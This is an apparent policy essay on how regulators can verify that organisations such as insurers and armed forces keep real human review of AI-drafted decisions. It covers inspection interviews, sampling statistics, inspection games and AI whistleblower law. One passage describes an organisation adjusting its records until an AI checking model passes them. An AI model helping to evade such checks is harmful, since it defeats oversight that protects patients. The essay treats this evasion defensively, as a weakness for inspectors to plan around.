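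### Interviewing the staff

Interviews can reveal why clinicians approve what they approve. To protect trade secrets, Baker and colleagues propose limiting interviews to a narrow scope that both sides have agreed on in advance. The company could ask its employees afterwards whether the inspector had gone beyond that scope. Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews at neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Wasil and colleagues suggest a semi-structured format, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on the answers.

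For the insurer, the agreed scope might cover how a clinician handles a file, how managers set targets, and what happens after a clinician rejects a draft. It would exclude the model's design and the insurer's prices. The inspector should choose whom to interview from the payroll and give everyone about the same amount of time, so that a long interview doesn't mark anyone out as an informant. (Clinicians who want to report a violation on their own initiative need a separate channel.)

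Interviews expose lies mainly through inconsistencies, so the inspector has to question people separately and compare their accounts. It's better to ask what the clinician did the last time a patient's record failed to load, or who hears about it when someone rejects ten drafts in a day, than to ask "Do you read every file?", because everyone knows the right answer to that. People who have agreed only to claim that they read the files will have to invent the details, so their answers will vary much more than those of people who really do the work, which should show only small differences in memory.

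How reliable this is depends on how well the staff can coordinate. If each interview had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the violation, twelve interviews would expose it with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72.

With three interviews the figure would be 0.27. But the interviews stop being independent once a manager has coached everyone to tell the same story, and a small group with a week to prepare could probably tell a simple story consistently. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would help but advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

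The inspector can make rehearsal harder by talking to people outside the group, such as the technicians who maintain the claims system, the staff who answer calls from hospitals, and clinicians who left last year. The inspector can also compare what people say with evidence they can't see. If a clinician describes carefully reviewing about forty files a day but the log shows a hundred, the clinician will have trouble explaining the difference. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes much of the success of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to this kind of comparison. The agency checks what a state declares against what its own inspectors find and against open sources such as news reports and scientific papers.

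Automation may leave fewer people to interview, but Baker and colleagues note that rules requiring human oversight could keep some of them in place. For example, an insurer that complies with the ten-minute minimum needs 25 clinicians, each of whom knows whether the reviews are real.

### Announced and unannounced visits

If the insurer has two weeks' notice of an inspection, it can make some kinds of evidence look better much more easily than others.

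| Evidence | What the insurer could do in two weeks | What would still give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Switch off automatic denials | The history of changes |
| Review times | Tell clinicians to slow down | A growing backlog |
| Staffing | Borrow clinicians from other departments | Last year's payroll |
| Targets | Withdraw them | Bonuses already paid |
| Interviews | Rehearse the answers | Former staff |

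The insurer issues about 4,600 denials a week, but its twelve clinicians can review only about 2,200 at ten minutes each. If they follow the rule while the inspectors are in the building, about 2,400 files will pile up every week. An inspector who returns a month later and checks the queue may find that the clinicians cleared the backlog in a few days, too fast to have spent ten minutes on each file.

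The mapping and the walkthroughs are better done on announced visits, because they need the right people in the room and the documents ready. Unannounced visits let the inspector see an ordinary day, check live permissions, and interview people before anyone has coached them. A sensible schedule would have one long announced visit a year and a few short unannounced ones, on dates the inspector draws at random. Many clinicians work from home, so an inspector who arrives unannounced may find an empty office. The inspector should therefore have the right to connect to the review queue at any time and watch the decisions come in.

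States are much less willing than companies to accept surprise visits, because inspectors might see military secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that several treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia set quotas for inspections, and that inspections tend to come with precautions against espionage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, a member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and the accused state may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. Twelve hours would also be enough time to change the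 settings on a targeting system, so an inspector checking the commander's twenty seconds would learn more from recordings made before anyone knew of the visit.

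## Sampling individual decisions

The staffing calculation can prove that the insurer broke the limit, but not which denials were involved. To learn how clinicians reached particular decisions, an inspector has to take a sample of the 240,000 denials and, for each one, check the times, reread the patient's file and perhaps question the clinician. At an hour or two per case, the inspector can review a few hundred denials, or a few thousand at most.

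### How many decisions to examine

Let p be the share of denials that break the limit, and d the chance that examining one of them reveals the violation. A denial picked at random then exposes the insurer with probability pd and looks clean with probability 1 − pd. If the inspector picks n denials at random, the chance that they all look clean is

(1 − pd)ⁿ.

For a detection probability of 95 percent, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

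n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − pd), rounded up.

When pd is small, n is close to 3 ÷ pd, which is easy to work out in one's head.

| Share of denials that break the limit | Chance of recognizing one (d) | Denials to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (2,400 a year) | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 598 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% (240 a year) | 1 | 2,995 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of denials. A sample of 299 would work as well for an insurer with 24 million denials as for one with 240,000. If every review were nominal, 14 files would be enough to detect a violation, even with d at 0.2.

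A regulator who asks for 200 records would catch a 1 percent violation rate with probability 0.87 if d were 1, but only 0.33 if d were 0.2.

A clean sample can show only that the rate of violations is below some level, with a stated confidence, and not that the insurer never broke the limit. NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, makes the same point about pests in shipments of plants. Here the rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, which still allows for more than 2,000 patients whose denials nobody reviewed. Plant inspectors commonly use 99 percent confidence for plants that will go into the ground, and 80 to 95 percent for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. A legislature could also demand more confidence where mistakes are worse. Going from 95 to 99 percent would raise the sample from 299 to 459.

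### Recognizing a violation on file

The inspector chooses n but has much less control over d, which is the most likely source of error in the calculation. A clinician who opened the patient's record, waited ten minutes and approved the draft leaves almost the same file as one who read it. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, sampling generally doesn't suit controls that leave no documentary evidence. Exercising judgement is a control that leaves almost no such evidence.

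The formula also treats each examination as an independent chance of detection, which may be badly wrong. If the insurer's software fabricates a convincing ten-minute review in every record, the examinations will either all succeed or all fail. An inspector with a 20 percent chance of recognizing the fabrication has the same chance whether the sample is ten files or ten thousand.

Proper reviews can look suspicious too. Suppose 2 percent of them look nominal on file, perhaps because the case was easy and the clinician wrote little. With p at 1 percent and d at 0.5, a sample of 598 files would contain about three real violations that look suspicious and about twelve proper reviews that look suspicious. The inspector would need to sample roughly 10,000 files to tell this insurer from an honest one just by counting suspicious files. Following up each suspicious file with evidence from outside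 the log, such as the clinician's phone records or an interview, would take far less work.

Interviews can also raise d directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of work at an AI developer and have the people responsible explain them without help from AI, much as in a thesis defence. If nobody can, work on that piece stops until somebody does. The paper calculates that 17 audits would give a 99 percent chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail an audit. The arithmetic is right (0.75¹⁷ is about 0.008), but it assumes that questioning always exposes a lack of understanding.

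An inspector could question the insurer's clinicians in the same way, but would need to do so soon after the decision, because a clinician who spends ten minutes on each denial decides about 9,600 a year and won't remember one from last month. Planting cases with known errors is another way to raise d.

The inspector can also measure d instead of guessing it. The inspector could instruct a few clinicians to approve some test files without reading them, then mix those files into the sample and count how many the examiners recognize.

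### When a few violations matter

For a military strike, a rate may be the wrong thing to test. Suppose a treaty body wants to catch a state that let AI choose ten of its 10,000 targets. Nuclear inspectors have a formula for this kind of problem, since a state needs only a fixed amount of material for a bomb, however much it owns. If the inspector examines n of N items, each of D violations escapes the sample with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᴰ. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing them all, gives

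n = N(1 − b^(1/D)).

With N = 10,000, D = 10 and b = 0.05, n is about 2,590, more than a quarter of all strikes. The formula is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation needs at most three fewer samples in every case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

The IAEA worked through several examples in its 1982 safeguards manual. In one, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items containing about 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. A thief would have to empty at least 75 items, so the inspectors test 470. In another, a plant has 360 items containing 0.375 kg of plutonium each, and the inspectors test 48 to detect the loss of 8 kg.

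These sample sizes are large enough only if the test always detects a violation. If it detects one with probability d, n has to be 1/d times as large. With d at 0.5, the treaty body would need about 5,180 strikes. With d at 0.2, no sample would be enough, because even examining all 10,000 strikes would miss all ten violations with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, deal with weak instruments partly by enlarging the sample, which works only up to a point, and partly by using more sensitive instruments on smaller samples.

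The sensitive test can use a smaller sample because subtle cheating has to be spread over more items. In the uranium example, a quick test catches any item missing more than a fifth of its contents. A thief who takes only a fifth from each item would have to open 375 items instead of 75, so the inspectors need to measure only 96 items precisely.

The same reasoning applies to the insurer. Cutting each review from ten minutes to eight saves little per file, so it is worthwhile only if clinicians do it on a great many files. An inspector could therefore check the times on thousands of records and have an independent clinician redo only a hundred or so of the reviews.

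### How auditors choose their samples

Financial auditors begin with a tolerable rate, the highest rate of failures they would accept without changing their view of a control. In the PCAOB's example the tolerable rate is 5 percent, and an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the true rate is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain no failures only 4.6 percent of the time. Two or more failures may be enough to reject the control. One failure is harder to interpret, because a sample of 60 would contain one or none about 19 percent of the time at a true rate of 5 percent. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and keep 95 percent confidence has to start with 93 items.

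A tolerable rate of 5 percent would be far too lenient for the insurer, because it would allow 12,000 denials a year that violate the limit. Accountants can accept that rate because a payment without a manager's approval may still be proper, whereas under a delegation limit the missing decision is itself the violation.

Auditors can also divide the items into groups, or strata, and sample some more heavily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI. At the insurer, these are the denials that went out as drafted. The inspector could narrow this to the 24,000 denials that look most doubtful, such as those with overlapping reviews or those from the last day of a quarter. If that group contained 1,920 of the year's 2,400 violations, its violation rate would be 8 percent, and the inspector could sample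 36 files instead of 299 with about the same chance of finding at least one violation.

The insurer may work out which denials look doubtful and move its violations elsewhere. Under the method in the IAEA manual, inspectors sample every group heavily enough that, if the whole theft took place there, their chance of missing it would be only b. Spreading the theft over several groups then doesn't help the thief. A group with a share s of the theft escapes detection with probability bˢ, and since the shares add up to 1, the chance of missing the theft in every group is still b. The manual gives three examples in which 1,500 kg of missing uranium is spread over seven groups. In one, the inspectors have a 64 percent chance of missing the theft from the second group, but their chance of missing the theft in every group stays below 5 percent in all three.

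So the inspector should examine some denials that look doubtful and others chosen at random from the whole year, including from the groups that look safe. If the inspector could never select certain denials, someone could break the limit in those cases without the inspection detecting it.

### Why the insurer should not be able to predict the sample

If the inspector always examined denials from March, the insurer would need proper reviews only in March. Choosing files at random after the year ends prevents this, because the insurer has to decide how to handle each file before anyone knows which ones the inspector will pick. The hashes would reveal any later changes to the chosen records.

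Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces them to work by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, whose aim was to monitor arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The small example that follows uses invented figures, in millions of dollars a year. The regulator's figures represent the cost of inspecting and the harm to patients.

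| | Proper review | Nominal review |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Insurer 0, regulator −1 | Insurer −16, regulator −5 |
| Regulator does not inspect | Insurer 0, regulator 0 | Insurer +4, regulator −20 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the regulator always inspected, the insurer would comply and the inspections would be wasted, but if the regulator stopped, the insurer would cheat. When the regulator inspects with probability x, nominal review earns the insurer 4(1 − x) − 16x, or 4 − 20x, which is zero at x = 0.2. In equilibrium, the regulator inspects one year in five on average. The insurer cheats with probability 1/16, the rate at which inspecting and not inspecting give the regulator the same expected loss, 1.25.

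The regulator can do better by announcing a 25 percent chance of inspection and sticking to it. The insurer would then lose 1 on average from nominal review, so it complies, and the regulator's expected cost falls to 0.25. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) explain in *Inspection Games over Time* that only the inspector can use this tactic, because an organization that intends to cheat can't credibly announce its plan. The announcement would make no difference if every loss to the regulator were an equal gain to the insurer.

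The insurer complies if the detection probability exceeds gain ÷ (gain + penalty), which is 4 ÷ 20, or 20 percent, here. If the penalty were only 0.4 instead of 16, the regulator would need a detection probability of more than 91 percent. Raising the fine is therefore often cheaper than enlarging the sample, if courts are willing to impose it.

If an inspector samples records from all twelve months at the end of the year, an organization never knows during the year that a month is safe from checking. Visits lack this advantage because the organization can see when the inspector has used them up. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives formulas for an inspector with a limited number of visits. Suppose there is one visit in twelve months and the penalty is four times what a month's violation earns. The best schedule has a 1 in 16 chance of a visit in each of the first eleven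 months and a 5 in 16 chance in December. An insurer planning a single violation would still gain 11/16 of a month's violation earnings on average, partly because it can cheat safely after the visit. Von Stengel finds that an inspector who commits to the random schedule in advance can induce compliance, but only while visits remain.

All these models assume that managers calculate the odds correctly. A manager who has never seen an inspection may consider one impossible, whatever the regulator has announced.

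### Decisions that never enter the records

Sampling cannot detect the 30,000 claims that the insurer might settle in a second system without decision records, however large n is. These violations are absent from the records the inspector samples from, so p is zero for them.

Researchers face the same limit when they check their own data. For *RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper on training models to train other models, reviewers compared 400 randomly chosen decision records with the messages they came from and accepted 98.75 percent as real decisions. According to the paper, this check can't show how many decisions the records left out.

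*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts that the IAEA's earlier inspection system concentrated on nuclear facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, partly by making it easier to inspect suspicious undeclared sites.

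Accountants solve the problem by starting from a different set of records. To find sales that a company left out of its books, *AS 2315* suggests sampling the shipping documents and checking whether each shipment was recorded as a sale. Similarly, the inspector of the insurer can start with people who received denials, or with hospitals that have unpaid claims, and look for each case in the insurer's records.

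Checking whether a record exists is much easier than judging whether a clinician paid attention, so d is close to 1. The 30,000 hidden denials would be one in nine of the true total of 270,000, so a random sample of 26 denials from outside would have a more than 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A larger sample would also show roughly what share of denials is missing. If 33 out of 300 were missing, the insurer's records would probably lack between 7 and 15 percent of its denials.

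The inspector needs to take some care to get a random sample from outside the insurer. Patients who complain are not typical, since many people never appeal and some never open the letter. Hospitals' lists are better because they also show claims that the insurer left unpaid, but small clinics keep poorer lists, and a hospital that the insurer owns is not an independent source. The inspector could also write to randomly chosen members of the health plan. Some cases will fail to match only because the hospital and the insurer use different claim numbers, so the inspector should ask about each missing record before calling it a violation.

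At the welfare ministry, the inspector would start with people whose payments stopped and ask which official decided each case. Military strikes are harder to sample this way, because the people who know most about them may be dead or on the other side of a front line. The inspector could still use news reports, hospital admissions and satellite images of damage to list strikes to look for in the military's records.

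### Checking every record with AI

Auditors sample records because human examiners are expensive, and AI has removed much of that cost. If each record and its attached documents came to 5,000 tokens, an AI model running on one server with eight H100 chips could process all 240,000 records in about two days.

When an AI reads every record, the result no longer depends on which records are drawn. If only 240 denials broke the limit, a sample of 299 would probably contain none of them, but the AI would read them all. It could also compare records and notice patterns that are very hard to see in a random sample, such as hundreds of justifications that reword the same paragraph, or a clinician who was apparently working in two offices at once.

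But *AS 2315* warns that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a misstatement. (An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026.) Similarly, a model that reads every record will miss denials that were never recorded, and it will have as much trouble as a person in telling whether someone spent ten minutes reading or waiting.

When violations are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct flags. Suppose the AI detects 90 percent of the 240 violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of proper reviews. It would flag 216 violations and about 2,400 proper reviews, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. If each flag took an hour to check, people would need about 2,600 hours.

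The inspector also depends on the checking system. A model that misreads one kind of falsified record may misread it 240,000 times, whereas human examiners miss different things. The insurer could run its records through a similar model before submitting them, and adjust its software until they pass. If the same company supplied the model that drafts denials and the model that checks them, both may miss the same problems. An inspector who accepts the checker's verdicts without examining the records is also performing a nominal review.

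*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for people to check AI decisions without reading all of them. A verifier gives each decision a confidence score. Experts audit every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-check a random share of the others. The threshold rises sharply when a spot check finds an error, so the experts audit more, and falls slightly when they find an error in a decision that scored below it.

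The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, in which case the experts simply have more to audit. On average, the share of errors that escape auditing differs from the chosen target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ number of errors,

where γ is the spot-check rate and η sets how far the threshold moves each time. With both at 0.05, the gap is at most 1 percentage point if there are 4,000 errors and 10 points if there are 400. With 40 errors the limit is 100 points, which is no guarantee at all. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest another measure for rare errors.

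They tested the method on tasks such as screening harmful requests and labelling data, and found that it greatly reduced the need for human auditing. To adapt it, an inspector would have the verifier score each denial for signs of nominal review. But the method assumes that an expert who audits a decision always recognizes an error, which amounts to setting d at 1. That assumption is wrong for a clinician who waited ten minutes and clicked "approve", no matter how many files the AI has read.

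## Getting insiders to report violations

Clinicians who wait out the timer know they aren't reading the files, and their colleagues and the manager who set the targets may know too. Tips from insiders like these already expose far more frauds than external audits do. But reporting an employer is risky, and many people who know about a violation keep quiet. A reporting program is meant to lower the risk and give people a reason to report.

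### Why people report

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two lists of well-known whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to record 58 details about the person, the organization, the wrongdoing and what followed.

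The typical whistleblower was a well-educated employee in their forties at a large organization. At least 87 percent apparently acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also bore a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least four of the 30 received death threats. (The lower figure counts only confirmed retaliation, while the upper one also counts the cases in which the sources were unclear.)

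These cases can't show what makes people report, because the sample includes only people who came forward and succeeded. Colleagues who stayed silent may have had equally strong principles. The sample also favors famous cases. Only four people sought anonymity, but anonymous informants rarely become famous. Dismissals make good stories, so the sample may overstate how often ordinary whistleblowers suffer. Even if the sample were representative, it has only 30 cases, so the true rate of confirmed retaliation could be anywhere from about 40 to 70 percent.

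Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the figure for financial motives is weak evidence of how many people would respond to a reward if one were offered.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, provides better evidence on rewards. It traces who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent, and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The paper attributes much of this gap to the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. The government pays for a large share of American health care, so the act covers many frauds there. Health care may differ in other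 ways that matter, such as how many employees handle each bill, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

The SEC has paid for tips since Congress set up its whistleblower program in 2010. A person whose information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Beri and Baker report that the program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and awarded about $255 million to 47 people, an average of $5.4 million each. The ratio of awards to tips, about 1 to 500, is a poor measure of how many tips were useful, because awards usually come years after the tip and two people sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips.

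### The OpenAI exit agreements

Much of the recent legislation on AI whistleblowers responds to a dispute at OpenAI. In 2024 the press revealed that the company had made departing employees sign a restrictive agreement or lose equity they had already earned. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the think tank LawAI, explains that the agreement would have barred anyone who signed it from ever criticizing OpenAI, even based only on public information.

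*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's terms. OpenAI apologized after the news broke and promised to drop the terms. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* also lists a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers to the SEC and a letter from five senators demanding information from OpenAI.

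The thirteen complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't illegal. Confidentiality agreements would be just as much of a problem for the insurer's clinicians. A court might refuse to enforce an agreement that stops someone from reporting a crime, but a clinician with a mortgage may not want to risk testing that. A delegation limit should therefore void such terms and require the insurer to tell its staff that they are void.

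The second complaint matters less here, because violating a binding delegation limit is illegal. That also helps insiders in the United States who need to disclose trade secrets. LawAI explains that a 2016 federal law protects people who disclose them in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could rely on that protection when describing how the insurer's model worked to report a breach of the limit, but not when doing so merely because they considered the model dangerous.

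### Designing a program for the insurer

The program should protect anyone likely to know about a violation. The insurer's staff clinicians come first, but protection should also extend to any contract clinicians, outside suppliers of the model, and consultants hired to set productivity targets. Former employees are useful because they have less to lose by reporting. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support organization, recommends covering outside groups such as those that evaluate AI models.

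It also recommends protecting anyone who reasonably believes their disclosure is true, even if it turns out to be wrong. This matters for delegation because a clinician sees only one queue. A clear-cut limit makes a reasonable belief easier to form. For example, a clinician who has to decide 100 denials in eight hours can work out that this leaves less than ten minutes for each, without knowing about the rest of the company.

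People often complain inside the organization before they go outside. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to someone internal, but at least 83 percent of the final reports went to an outsider. A law that protected only reports to the regulator would let the insurer dismiss a clinician for complaining to a supervisor. The law should protect both internal and external reports, and should not require anyone to report internally first, since a manager who learns of the complaint can warn others and tamper with the evidence.

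Anonymity is hard to provide in a small office. An anonymous tip about what a manager said at Tuesday's meeting still narrows the possible sources to the six people who were there. The regulator can help protect the source by disguising its response. If it already makes a few unannounced visits to the insurer each year on random dates, a visit prompted by a tip will look like any other. It can also request the suspicious records as part of a larger random batch.

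Some retaliation will happen anyway, and it is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which the executive disputes, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Many whistleblower laws therefore shift the burden of proof. Once employees show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court should also be able to reinstate an employee while the case continues, because seeing a clinician go three years without a salary before winning would discourage others from reporting.

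The program also needs a policy on accomplices. Between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample had taken part in the wrongdoing. At the insurer that share would probably be much higher, because the people who know most about nominal review are the ones doing it. A clinician who has signed thousands of denials without reading them might lose their medical licence by reporting. The law could promise lighter treatment to clinicians who report early and cooperate, while excluding the managers who designed the practice.

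The size of a reward depends on the size of the fine, since the whistleblower receives a share of it. If the insurer faced a fine of $16 million, as in the inspection game, a share of 10 to 30 percent would be $1.6 million to $4.8 million, enough to make up for a lost career. If the fine were $10,000, a clinician could receive at most $3,000. Beri and Baker suggest paying more than 30 percent in the AI industry, where whistleblowers may give up very high salaries. But the reward must stay below the fine, or the insurer and a clinician could arrange a violation, pay the fine and split the profit. Rewards may also tempt people to delay reporting so that the violation and the fine grow. The SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay, and a regulator of delegation limits should be able to do the same.

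Finally, a program needs enough staff to read the tips. In at least 40 percent of the cases, whistleblowers had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their report. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. At the 2024 volume, that would be at least 500 tips per person. A program for delegation limits would receive far fewer, so it could tell each person what it had done with their tip. If the regulator doesn't reply for a year, the clinician will probably assume that it ignored the tip, and so will colleagues who hear about it.

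### When the employer or state tries to block reports

A program like this works only if the clinician can reach the regulator. An armed force or an authoritarian government may watch its staff closely enough to prevent that. Encrypted messages won't help someone whose employer has compromised their computer or films them typing.

Baker and colleagues propose in-person visits instead. The inspector would secure an office near the inspected organization, and the agreement would require the organization to send its relevant staff there regularly for short private conversations. Because everyone goes and stays for the same length of time, a visit doesn't reveal who reported. An organization might leave out the people who know too much or send impostors. The inspector could check for this by comparing the visitors with public records and asking questions that only someone in that job could answer.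 The impostors could also report the deception.

At the insurer, visits to twenty-five clinicians and fifteen technical staff, at twenty minutes each, would take only about thirteen hours per round. A company the size of Amazon's cloud business, with around 100,000 employees, would have to limit visits to the people most likely to know about violations, which would give the inspector less coverage.

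Employees know what they did at work, even though many don't know that their organization is breaking a rule. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the parts of the organization's declarations that concern their own jobs. In a low-tech version, the organization puts its declarations on a computer in a supervised room. The employee reads the relevant part while representatives of both sides stand where they can't see the screen. This protects the organization's secrets from the inspector and keeps the organization from learning which lines the employee objected to.

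A clinician at the insurer might see five denials logged under their name the previous day and say whether they made each decision and whether the recorded times look right. This could expose borrowed logins and invented review times, even if the clinician had never suspected anything. If one in ten of the denials under a clinician's name were someone else's work, a sample of five would include at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. At that rate, 25 clinicians checking five denials each would almost certainly reveal at least one, provided they could tell which denials were theirs and answered honestly.

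The same proposal limits what employees may disclose, since no company or government would agree to private meetings where staff could disclose anything they liked. As with interviews, the two sides would agree in advance on what a report may contain, such as a general description of the violation and enough information to investigate it. Employees could not hand over models, code or data. An officer who reviews strikes might be allowed to say that reviews were shorter than declared and when this happened, but not to name the targets or describe the weapons.

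This kind of narrow reporting works well for delegation limits if the inspector already holds a hash of every decision record. The insider needs to supply only a date or a few claim numbers, and the inspector can demand the records from the organization, so the insider doesn't have to take any patient's file out of the building.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small and loyal group of accomplices could still keep the secret. The visits give people who are already willing to speak a safe way to do so, but someone whose family depends on the government's goodwill may say nothing even in a secure room.

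### What the law protects now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the AI models requiring the most computing power. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that the law bans contracts and policies that prevent employees from disclosing violations or catastrophic risks. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, they must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the board.

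Critics object mainly to how little the law lets people report. Any employee may report a violation of the law, but only staff responsible for addressing the risk of serious safety incidents may report a danger that breaks no law. That danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, and worries that people will stay silent because nobody can calculate such a figure in advance. The law does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing. The state can fine companies with revenues of more than $500 million at most $10,000 for retaliation.

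Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. Luskin (2025) is also critical in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits the law with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

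The threshold would be useless for delegation even if SB 53 covered insurers. Nominal review harms patients one at a time, over months, so it could contribute to hundreds of deaths without any single incident meeting the threshold.

New York, by contrast, removed whistleblower protections from its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect without them in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the removed section protected employees and contractors of AI developers who reported safety concerns. AI workers in the state must therefore rely on its general whistleblower law. That law limits the loss because it covers contractors and protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims.

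In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an anonymous online portal. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reports that James can sue under existing laws on data security, privacy and fraud, and under the RAISE Act once it takes effect. Her appeal covered how companies develop AI products, not how other organizations use them. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reports that in November James set up a unit to protect residents from harms caused by AI, which could take tips about organizations that use AI.

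No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law or a substantial and specific danger. A person who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with back pay and damages. The bill is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

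Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried another route in June 2026 by proposing nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a House discussion draft from the same month, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

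Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think Grassley's bill already does most of what a strong law should. They would add a ban on contracts that discourage reporting, modelled on an SEC rule, and let courts step in as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. They would also protect people who go public after other channels have failed or when danger is imminent.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, passed in 2019, is broader than the American laws in most respects. It protects workers, contractors, job applicants, former staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive offers no rewards, and each member state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that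 act. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, this protection starts in August 2026.

### Protecting people at organizations that use AI

These AI laws mostly protect people at the companies that build models. METR's summary of frontier AI rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU describes duties for developers such as OpenAI and Google. But excessive delegation happens at insurers, ministries and armed forces, most of which have never trained a large model.

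Staff at these organizations often have more protection than the AI laws alone provide, because general whistleblower laws apply in any industry if the employer has broken the law. The table shows which protections the insurer's clinicians or the welfare ministry's officials could use.

| Law | What people may report | Use to someone reporting excessive delegation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Violations and catastrophic risks at frontier AI developers | None at an insurer |
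| California's general law | A suspected violation of any law | Covers a clinician employed by the insurer, but not a contractor |
| New York's general law | Violations, and substantial dangers to public health or safety | Covers employees and contractors |
| EU directive | Breaches of many EU laws, including data protection and the AI Act | Covers reports about automated decisions now, and about the AI Act's oversight rules once they start to apply |
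| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI-related violations of federal law, and substantial dangers | None until Congress passes it |

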